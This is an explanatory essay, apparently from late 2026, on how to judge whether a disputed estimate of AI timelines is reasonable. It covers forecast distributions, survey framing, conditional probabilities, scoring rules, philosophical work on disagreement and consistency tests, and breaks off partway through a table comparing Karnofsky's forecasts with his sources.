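# How to judge whether a disputed estimate of AI timelines is reasonable

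## What a timeline estimate says, and how far apart estimates are now

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as people, or transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The estimates come from surveys of researchers, forecasting platforms, models that project trends in computing power, and individuals who weigh all of these to make their own. Governments, funders and people choosing a career use them to decide what is urgent.

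Estimates of AI timelines are far apart. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research during 2027, while many experts don't expect the chance of AGI to reach 50% until around the middle of the century. We don't yet know who is right, and by the time we do, most of the decisions that depend on the answer will have been made. Anyone who wants to rely on an estimate, or call it unreasonable, has to judge it before then. Much of that work is finding out what the estimate means, because a year alone, such as "2030", leaves most of that out.

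### The curve behind the date

A full timeline estimate is a curve that gives the probability that the target event will have happened by the end of each future year. The curve can never fall, and it need not reach 100%, because the event may never happen.

Three summaries of the curve are common. The mode is the most probable year, where the curve climbs most steeply. The median is the year the curve crosses 50%, so the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come before it as after. The 80% interval runs from the year the curve crosses 10% to the year it crosses 90%, leaving a 10% chance on each side.

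Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project known for early estimates, publishes full probability distributions. The philosopher Toby Ord reproduces one from 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, for the arrival of an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such an AI will exist by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to sometime after 2050. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later.

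These summaries differ so much because the curve is lopsided. The event cannot happen earlier than now, but it could happen decades later than expected, so the curve has a long tail to the right, which makes the median later than the mode. By Kokotajlo's own figures, there was a 73% chance that his most probable year would pass without the event.

Readers often confuse the most likely year (the mode) with the median. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and much of the press took that year as the team's forecast. In November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander has since given his own estimates for AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He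 gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, but the scenario he finds most likely has such AI in 2031, so someone could accurately report either 2031 or 2034 as his estimate.

### How the target moves the answer

In the longest-running survey of AI researchers, the forecast date depends heavily on what respondents are asked to predict. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in 2016 and 2022, and again for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. One question asked about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching that point by 2047. Another question asked when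 all occupations would become fully automatable, and the combined median was 2116.

That is a gap of 69 years within one survey, which is odd because the later event looks like a consequence of the earlier one. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But respondents had instructions to consider feasibility and leave adoption aside, so deployment should not have affected their answers, though perhaps it did. People may also find it easier to imagine machines doing "tasks" than replacing every surgeon and every priest.

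Even when the target is fixed, estimates depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts gave some respondents probabilities and asked for the years, while it gave others years and asked for the probabilities. Both forms would produce the same curve if people had a consistent one in mind. According to Sarma and colleagues, differences in framing within one definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

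The median reported from a survey of researchers also depends on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst then fits a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combines the distributions into one. Both steps require judgement.

AI Impacts collected a fourth round of answers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, the median date for machines being better than people at every task was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. The date for automating all occupations was 2098, still 56 years later. The survey team said it did not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and question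 form may contribute. There are other reasons to treat the 2042 figure with care. About 10% of those invited replied, leaving 1,580 usable respondents. The team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues from which it drew its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published.

With a looser definition of AGI, an estimate can place its arrival in the past. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey that the news site Cybernews ran among 103 researchers in the first days of October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. By that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample is too small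 for the percentages to be reliable, but no respondent could sensibly have said AGI already exists if it had been defined as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

There can also be a delay between AI being able to do jobs and actually doing them. Alexander estimates separately how long it will take to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does even half of them, giving a 25% chance that it takes under three years and a 50% chance that it takes under ten. Someone who uses "AGI" to mean the second event can therefore agree entirely with Alexander about the technology and still name a date a decade later.

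### Taking the condition off a forecast

Many published estimates of AI timelines are conditional, meaning they apply only if some assumption holds. The survey asked respondents to suppose that science continues undisrupted. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* contrasts an ordinary question, whether the Democrats will win the next election, with a conditional one, what would happen to the stock market if they did. People tend to leave out the condition when they repeat an AI timeline estimate.

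The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, asked a standing panel of AI experts two questions between 20 April and 11 May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half the panellists will agree that AGI exists; the median answer was 80%. The second was when this will happen, supposing that it does, and the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Headlines of "AGI by 2050" use only the 50% figure from the second question, which assumes that the panel will agree before 2100.

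To get the plain probability of AGI by 2050, multiply the chance that it comes at all before 2100 by the chance that it comes by 2050 if it does:

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

So the panel gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, not 50%. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional median, the year in which the chance reaches 50% without assuming the condition, is reached when the conditional chance is 62.5%, because 0.80 × 0.625 = 0.50. A straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that in about 2057 or 2058, so leaving out the condition makes the median look seven or eight years earlier than it is.

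The result is an approximation, because 80% and 50% are medians of answers to different questions, and the median person on one question may not be the median person on the other. In a hypothetical panel of three, the first person gives a 90% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a 20% chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80% and 50%, and the third gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, as in the real panel, and their product is 40%. But the three people's unconditional chances of AGI by 2050 are 18%, 40% and 27%, with a median of 27%. We would need the real panel's individual answers to know how far off its figure is.

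### Where the estimates stand in late 2026

The most recent estimates, which also give the earliest dates, come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November. The post uses two targets. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather have only automated researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is close to the target of the Kokotajlo curve that Ord reproduced.

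That curve is already out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. The team shortened its timelines much more in November, mainly because a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. All the forecasters on the team now give Top-Expert-Dominating AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. Earlier in the year Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a very similar milestone a 27% chance by a slightly later date.

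Others are less alarmed by the same evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under one half. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts the trend and says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark charts and the forecasts based on them imply.

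Since 2020, Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' predictions, has asked when the first "general AI system" will appear (Anthony, 2020, *When will the first general AI system be devised*). The question sets concrete tests. One of them, repeated in Manifold's question of the same title, is a two-hour conversation by text, image and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. The Metaculus page showed a median of June 2033 in October 2025. By mid-March 2026, according to a copy at Longterm Wiki, the median was September 2032. Both figures predate the METR report.

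Heads of AI companies seldom publish probability distributions. *AI 2027* noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and Sarma and colleagues found leaders of frontier laboratories still saying one to four years in early 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has come closest to giving a distribution. He wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030. The Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, personally expects AI as good as the best human expert in almost every field around the end of 2027.

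| Whose estimate | Made in | Target | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures team (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, if nobody slows development much | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures team (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Amodei, quoted by Forethought | February 2025 | "Country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026–27, almost certainly by 2030 |
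| Metaculus, copied by Longterm Wiki | March 2026 | First system to pass a fixed set of tests | Median September 2032 |
| Ord, in Forethought | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead |
| AI researchers, in Portfolio | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median 2042 |
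| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if that happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Same target and condition | Median 2050 |

The superforecasters in the table are people whom the organisers of earlier forecasting tournaments picked out for their accuracy.

### How forecasters score a probability

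Once outcomes are known, forecasters have standard ways to grade the probabilities people gave beforehand. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen, across many forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good calibration doesn't require much insight. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

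A scoring rule gives each forecast its own score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

Suppose Ann gives 60% to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, and Ben gives 10%.

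| | Ann (60%) | Ben (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| It happens: Brier score | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| It happens: logarithmic score | 0.51 | 2.30 |
| It does not happen: Brier score | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| It does not happen: logarithmic score | 0.92 | 0.11 |

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ben believes 10%, his expected Brier score is 0.09 if he says 10% (one chance in ten of 0.81, nine in ten of 0.01) and a worse 0.10 if he says 0%. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize extreme claims. If Ben had said 0% and been wrong, his Brier score would have been 1, the worst possible, but his logarithmic score would have been infinite.

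A person who answers 50% to every question gets a Brier score of 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of studies that compare language models with human forecasters, cites one in which a model scored 0.0934 on 177 Metaculus questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Critics doubt that the model would keep even this small lead on other questions.

AI timeline estimates are hard to check because each curve can be compared with only one outcome, which may come decades later. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of who forecast better. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, Ann will have the better score, but Ben could still be perfectly calibrated, because events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

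### Whether two people disagree at all

Some disagreements about timelines disappear when both sides write down their probability curves. In Ord's example, an enthusiast insists that AI could transform the world within a few years, and a sceptic replies that ten or 20 years is more likely than a few. Ord believes both statements. The enthusiast is talking about the early part of the curve, where the stakes are high, and the sceptic is talking about where most of the probability lies.

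In 2023, by contrast, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast the same thing in the same format, which was when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, so they really did disagree, though Ord points out that their three probability curves overlapped a good deal.

The estimates from the AI Futures team and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel are harder to compare, partly because their targets differ. The AI Futures team's target is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher bar than the panel's, which is AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in each occupation. But the panel's AGI must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and most of the panel must accept it as AGI. The higher bar makes the AI Futures team's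 date later, and the extra conditions make the panel's later, so these differences are unlikely to account for more than a few years.

The estimates also rest on different conditions. Without the assumption that AGI comes before 2100, the panel's figure is about 20% by 2039. The AI Futures figures are conditional on no deliberate slowdown. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI Futures forecaster gave a one-in-three chance to a slowdown that pushed the event past 2027. Then 35–65% before 2028 would fall to about 23–43%.

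Both estimates are now probabilities of arrival by a date, so they describe the same part of the curve, but they still differ. The more cautious members of the AI Futures team give a slightly higher probability to arrival within the next 14 months than the median expert gave to arrival within the next 13 years. Timing may explain some of the gap, since the panel answered half a year before the METR report and might answer differently today, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

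## What "reasonable" can mean other than "close to my own estimate"

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo asked readers of the forum LessWrong what people who thought AGI was 20 or more years away expected the 2020s to look like. In the comments under *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, he wrote that the people whose views he found reasonable had medians from about two to about 40 years away. He added that estimates of 50 years or more were rare among experts on timelines and "pretty silly". The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most comprehensive study he knew of, a report by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, had a median 35 years away and gave a 35% chance that AGI was 50 or more years away. Surveys of machine-learning researchers gave even later dates.

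Kokotajlo replied that he wasn't claiming a public consensus. He based his range on private knowledge that the estimates of everyone he considered reasonable fell within it. The range is hard to use as a standard because he may have judged people reasonable partly by their timelines, which would make the reasoning circular. It would be evidence if he had chosen them on other grounds, such as the quality of their work, but he gave no such grounds. He and Ngo agreed to use numbers instead of the words "short" and "long", but this didn't settle what would make an estimate of 50 years unreasonable.

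Any range a judge draws around their own view has the same defect. For the 2023 forecasts about fully remote jobs, *AI Timelines* lists medians of 4 years away for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil. Suppose each forecaster calls a median reasonable if it is within a factor of four of his or her own.

| Judge | Medians the judge accepts | Verdict on Kokotajlo (4) | Verdict on Cotra (13) | Verdict on Erdil (40) |
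|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1 to 16 years | – | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
| Cotra | About 3 to 52 years | Reasonable | – | Reasonable |
| Erdil | 10 to 160 years | Unreasonable | Reasonable | – |

All three apply the same rule, and whether Erdil's estimate passes depends on who is judging it, not on his evidence or reasoning.

A judge who finds an estimate 30 years from his own has learned that somebody has probably made a mistake, but not who. The philosopher David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, compares this to two watches that show different times. If my watch reads 4:10 and my friend's equally reliable watch reads 4:20, I have a new reason to think hers is fast, and just as good a reason to think mine is slow. I have no reason to trust my watch more just because it is mine.

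### Whether the same evidence can support two estimates

We could instead call an estimate reasonable if the forecaster's evidence supports it. Philosophers disagree about how many estimates that allows. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim, and permissivism is the denial of uniqueness. *Doxastic Permissiveness and the Promise of Truth* takes its statement of uniqueness from Roger White, who credits Richard Feldman. If two forecasters with identical evidence give AGI by 2035 a 20% and a 60% chance, uniqueness implies that at least one of them has misread the evidence, while permissivism allows that neither may have.

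Christensen argues for uniqueness with a medical case. Two doctors examine the same patient, read the same literature, and find that only two theories fit the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data slightly better. The first doctor gives A 65% and the second gives it 35%, because they weigh simplicity and fit differently. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the treatment for A is excruciating. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't say that his colleague's 35% is exactly as well supported as his own 65% and still order the painful treatment. If he believes his colleague's way of weighing evidence leads to equally accurate beliefs, he has no reason to expect his own to be more accurate in this case, and if he believes it doesn't, he shouldn't call it equally rational.

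A funder who relies on timelines can end up in the doctor's position. Suppose one adviser puts most weight on trends in computing power and another on how slowly past technologies spread. If she accepts that both weightings are equally good, she will struggle to explain why she spends as if only the first adviser were right.

In defence of permissivism, Thomas Kelly points out that people can care to different degrees about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, so a bold person believes a claim when a cautious one suspends judgement. This works best for yes-or-no beliefs, and it's less clear how it would make both 20% and 60% reasonable. Miriam Schoenfield holds that people can reasonably have different standards for getting from evidence to belief, each expecting their own standards to lead to the truth. White had offered several arguments against the strongest form of permissivism,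 which holds that the same evidence could make it rational to believe a claim or to believe its opposite. Brueckner and Bundy reconstruct those arguments in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"* and conclude that they fail. But *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* criticizes permissivists for looking for counterexamples without explaining how far the permission extends.

Someone judging timelines needs to know how much disagreement the same evidence allows, but neither permissivism nor uniqueness supplies a range of years. Uniqueness doesn't require a single number, because the one correct response to thin evidence might be a spread of probabilities, as Christensen notes. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* argues that permissivism fails to make both sides faultless in many philosophical disputes. Forecasters also rarely have the same evidence.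 A researcher inside an AI company sees unpublished results that an academic doesn't, so even if uniqueness is true, the two can reach different estimates and both be right about what their own evidence supports.

### Judging someone without assuming they are wrong

The judge still needs a way to assess the other person that doesn't start from the judge's own answer. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen proposes a rule he calls Independence. When I evaluate another person's belief about a claim to decide whether to change my own, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief. The rule blocks an argument I could otherwise use in any disagreement: "She disagrees with me about P. P is true. So she is wrong about P, and I can ignore her."

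Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends split the bill in their heads, as they have done many times, and in past disagreements each has been right equally often. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Neither can reasonably conclude from their own answer that the other made the mistake.

The extreme restaurant case seems to break the rule. The friend announces that each share is $450, which is more than the whole bill. Surely I can dismiss that answer, because a share can't exceed the total. But that is also one of my reasons for believing that the answer isn't $450, so I seem to be using my own reasoning on the disputed question.

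Christensen replies that I'm relying on a fact about my method. Comparing a share with the total is a check that people hardly ever get wrong, far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and my friend has evidently not made it. If I had come up with $450 myself, I would have rejected it for the same reason. Strong confidence alone would not be enough. In another of his cases, a friend has one ticket in a million-ticket lottery, and we have to add three six-digit figures to find its number. We each do the sum, and I find that she has lost while she says she has won. Before hearing her answer, I was rightly more than 99.9999% sure that she had lost, but now I have to become much less sure, because my addition is no better than hers.

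Kokotajlo treated a median of 50 years or more as the equivalent of a $450 share of the restaurant bill. To justify that under Independence, he would need a check that is much more reliable than the disputed forecasting and that the people with long timelines have skipped. An estimate that gives AGI a higher chance by 2035 than by 2040 fails such a check, because the chance that AGI has arrived by a given year can't be lower for a later year. A median of 50 years looks much more like a $45 share, because it doesn't fail any check of that kind. The argument against it consists of views about trends, algorithms and bottlenecks, which are what the two sides disagree about.

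Among the critics of Independence, Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey describe cases in which I have worked out the bill repeatedly, on paper and with a calculator, and got $43 each time, while my friend, who seems to have done the same, got $45. It seems reasonable to stick with $43, and the critics say that only my own calculation can justify this. Christensen answers that two people who both check that carefully almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. One of us may be joking, drunk, or only pretending to check. I can rule these out more easily for myself than for my friend, and this reasoning doesn't rely on my calculation, because I could have done it before seeing the bill.

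Kelly objects that the rule discards evidence. Suppose two people consider the same evidence, which supports a probability of 0.2, and one says 0.2 while the other says 0.8. If both must set aside their own reasoning and move to 0.5, it no longer seems to matter that one of them read the evidence correctly. Christensen answers that disagreement is only one piece of evidence. The person who said 0.8 still has the original evidence, which should have led him to 0.2 in the first place, so the two are not equally rational even after both move to 0.5. An estimate can therefore survive an independent assessment and still be a bad reading of the evidence.

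It is harder to decide how much of my reasoning to set aside when I judge someone who disagrees with me. Christensen imagines a stranger in a foil hat who rejects nearly everything I believe. If I set aside everything he disputes, I have nothing left to judge him by. Christensen therefore holds that how much I should revise my view depends on how strong my independent reasons are for thinking the other person is as well informed and careful as I am. I have hardly any such reasons in the stranger's case. Christensen also suggests, tentatively, setting aside only the disputed steps. If my friend agrees that each share of the bill is $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar but still insists on $45, I can use the $42.87 as evidence that she is wrong.

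If two forecasters agree on how fast computing power will grow and how much of it transformative AI would need, and differ only on the date, a judge can check each date against those shared premises. But when they also disagree about which trends matter and whether benchmarks measure anything useful, the judge has little common ground for assessing either forecast.

In a later paper, *Formulating Independence*, Christensen sharpens the difference between relying on my reasoning and relying on facts about it. If I know that my friend is bad at sums involving sevens, and the bill has three sevens in it, I may count that against her answer. He applies this to a counterexample from Andrew Moon. A reliable source tells Boris that Peggy is at the party and that, if she is, Quinn is unreliable about where she is. Quinn then says Peggy isn't there. Boris can dismiss what Quinn says, but he seems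 to need the disputed claim that Peggy is there to do it. Christensen thinks he needs only the fact that a reliable source told him both things. Similarly, suppose a trustworthy insider tells someone judging a timelines estimate that AI research has sped up and that outsiders haven't seen the data. That person can then give less weight to an outsider who denies the speedup.

Independence doesn't settle how far the judge should then revise their own estimate. Christensen thinks they should often revise it a lot, but *From Independence to Conciliationism* disputes that this follows from Independence. The rule is useful even to a judge who never revises their estimate, because it limits what counts as a reason for calling another person's estimate unreasonable.

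### Definitions from actuaries and earthquake engineers

Some professions have to judge estimates long before the outcome is known, and have written standards for doing so. American actuaries follow Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 27 when they choose assumptions for pension plans, such as future inflation or investment returns. Under the standard, a reasonable assumption suits the purpose of the measurement, reflects the actuary's professional judgement, and takes account of relevant current and historical data. It also reflects the actuary's estimate of future experience, the estimates implicit in market prices, or both. It must have no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism, apart from a margin for bad outcomes that the actuary discloses. Different actuaries will choose different assumptions under the standard, and all of them can be reasonable.

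Two of these requirements carry over easily to timelines. Purpose matters, because an estimate good enough for deciding whether to write an emergency plan may be too rough for choosing the year in which to spend an endowment. And a forecaster who moves a date earlier out of caution should say so, and by how much. The requirement of no significant bias is harder to apply, because actuaries can compare decades of inflation assumptions with actual inflation, and there is no such record for AGI. The appeal to professional judgement also depends on a profession with examinations and a disciplinary process, and AI forecasting has neither. Without them, "reflects professional judgement" comes close to "a person I respect believes it", the standard Kokotajlo's range started from.

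The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a problem more like that of AI timelines, because it has to judge estimates of earthquakes so rare that a reactor site may have no record of one. Its guidance uses a method devised in the 1990s by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). A study must represent the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, the center is the best-supported interpretation, the body is the spread of probability around it, and the range includes outlying interpretations that experts can still defend. The study team considers the data, models and methods that the wider technical community has proposed, hears from advocates of each model, and weights the models, while a review panel follows the work. The goal was originally to represent the views that the informed technical community would hold if it had done the study itself.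 Under the later wording, a study must represent the defensible interpretations regardless of how many experts hold them.

By this standard, an estimate can be unreasonable because of what it leaves out. A timeline distribution based on only one trend would fail, even if its median turned out to be right, unless its author had considered the rival models and explained why they got little weight. But the standard is meant for distributions offered on behalf of a whole field. In the SSHAC process, an individual may argue for a single model because someone else weighs the models, and published timelines seldom make clear whether the author is arguing for one model or weighing several. Seismologists also agree on a good deal of physics, which helps them decide what is defensible, and AI forecasters have no equivalent.

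### Tests that don't need the judge's own estimate

Some tests give the same result whatever the judge's own timelines are. The simplest is whether a forecaster's probabilities for different dates and events are consistent with each other. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do every remote job by 2040, and a 60% chance that it will be able to do every job of any kind by then. Every job includes every remote job, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. If she bet at her own odds, anyone could guarantee that she lost money by selling her, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AI can do every job by 2040, and buying from her, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if AI can do every remote job by then. If both tickets paid, the payouts would cancel and she would lose 10 cents. She would also lose 10 cents if neither paid. If AI could do every remote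 job but not every other job, she would owe a dollar on the second ticket and lose $1.10 in total.

The survey medians of 2047 for AI being able to do every task and 2116 for every occupation seem inconsistent. But a group's medians can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent, so checking for consistency works best on individuals.

A second test is whether the estimate defines its event clearly enough for a stranger to tell if it had happened. In the thread under *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*, one commenter was willing to endorse a date of around 2050 for transformative AI but wouldn't give a date for AGI until Kokotajlo defined it. Kokotajlo suggested Cotra's "virtual professional", without her requirements that it be fast and cheap, and the commenter then said around 2050 or a bit later. Another commenter found that he had been estimating when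 AI transforms the world, while Kokotajlo had been estimating when it becomes largely too late to influence how that goes.

It also helps to ask what evidence would change the estimate. In one online debate, a forecaster who expected AGI soon said that if AI made no significant progress on long-term memory and exploratory work within four years, he would admit he had been totally wrong about something. By contrast, one person replied in the 2021 thread that he expected AI to become quite helpful for copy-editing, but that if good AI copy-editors hadn't arrived by 2030, his best explanation would be that no competent organisation had tried. He may have had good grounds for that, but he would then have learned little from their absence about how hard AI is.

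Once a forecaster names the evidence that would change her estimate, we can check whether her numbers are consistent. Suppose she gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and says a certain result, which she thinks is 40% likely, would raise this to 50%. Then the result's absence must lower her estimate to about 17%, because 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.17 is about 0.30. If she says its absence would leave her estimate at 30%, her numbers are inconsistent.

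Finally, a judge can ask whether the forecaster accepts the same form of argument when it supports the opposite conclusion. Kokotajlo used this test on Ngo: if calling 20 years "long" implicitly assumes a consensus, so does calling 10 years "short". A judge can use it on Kokotajlo as well. He argued that information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others seem to hold it, had made timelines in his community too long. Ngo had raised the same worry about claims of consensus behind short timelines. Either could be right, but neither can treat "people are copying each other" as a good argument only when it favours his own side. Evidence about whether copying lengthens or shortens timelines would help. Kokotajlo offered some, which he called weak, including an informal poll in which people gave shorter timelines when he asked for their own inside view than when he asked for their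 view all things considered.

Passing these tests doesn't show that an estimate is good. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2100 and someone who gives it 99% by 2028 could both be coherent, define what they are forecasting, name their evidence and argue even-handedly. Failing a test is more informative, because it identifies a fault the forecaster should recognise too.

### How much a forecaster should change their mind

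A record of one person's probabilities over time allows a more exact check. A Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory as evidence comes in, can't expect her estimate to move in a particular direction. If she knew that tomorrow's number would be higher, she should raise today's. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) use this fact in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* to derive a test of whether a person changes her mind too much or too little. The test doesn't require knowing the right probability at any point.

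The test uses two quantities. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If the probability goes from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

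A Bayesian whose current probability is p expects the next probability, q, to equal p on average. The right-hand side therefore averages zero at each step, and so does its total over any number of steps.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, so initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, and movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and movement is 5/16. Each happens half the time, so average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

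Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 20% to 50%, back to 20%, and up to 50% again. Each of the three changes is 0.3, which squared is 0.09, so total movement is 0.27. On average, that much movement should come with an equal fall in uncertainty. Her uncertainty instead rose by 0.09, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

One series is weak evidence, even if it looks as bad as this one. A Bayesian at 20% can jump to 50% at most 40% of the time, since otherwise her average later estimate would exceed 20%. Similarly, she can drop from 50% to 20% at most 62.5% of the time. So a perfect Bayesian could follow this exact path up to one time in ten (0.4 × 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.1). If a critic picked out this forecaster because of her swings, even a one-in-ten path is little evidence against her. To reject a single series with 95% confidence, the simplest of Augenblick and Rabin's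 bounds requires movement of 20 times the starting uncertainty. Here that is 3.2, or 36 swings of 30 points each. They have tighter bounds, but her movement of 0.27 isn't close to any of those they report for a forecaster who starts at 50%.

The test has more power when it pools many series. The paper's rule of thumb is to have total movement of at least 3, which would take about a dozen forecasters like this one. In forecasts by more than 3,000 people on nearly 300 geopolitical events, the test found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. In the paper's model, overreacting to news and neglecting base rates both produce excess movement, while underreacting and clinging to a first impression produce too little.

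This test is hard to apply to timelines because forecasters usually publish a new median date rather than a probability. For the closely related case of a series of expected values, Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement is too much, because some process would make any given series likely. The test requires repeated probabilities for the same event by the same deadline, so a series is useless if the definition of AGI changes between updates. The test also can't catch a single forecaster whose probabilities barely move, because it never rejects one series for moving very little.

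### Checking an estimate against its own sources

In 2022 a team looked for flaws in the AI timelines of Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, as part of a red-teaming exercise. Karnofsky had given transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The reviewers asked whether he had read his sources correctly, whether those sources were representative of the best evidence, and whether his forecast followed from them, rather than comparing his numbers with their own. Karnofsky has also named ranges of estimates he could sympathise with, which is a different kind of standard.

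Karnofsky listed nine in-depth pieces. The reviewers focused on the three with numerical forecasts: a survey of AI researchers, Cotra's report, and a report that estimated the chance of AGI from base rates, such as how often ambitious research goals succeed.

| Source | Whose reading | Chance by 2036 | Chance around mid-century | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | Karnofsky | About 20% | About 50% (2060) | About 70% |
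| Survey of AI researchers | Reviewers | 25% | 49% (2060) | 69% |
| Cotra's report | Karnofsky | Over 10% | About 50% (2055) | About 80% |
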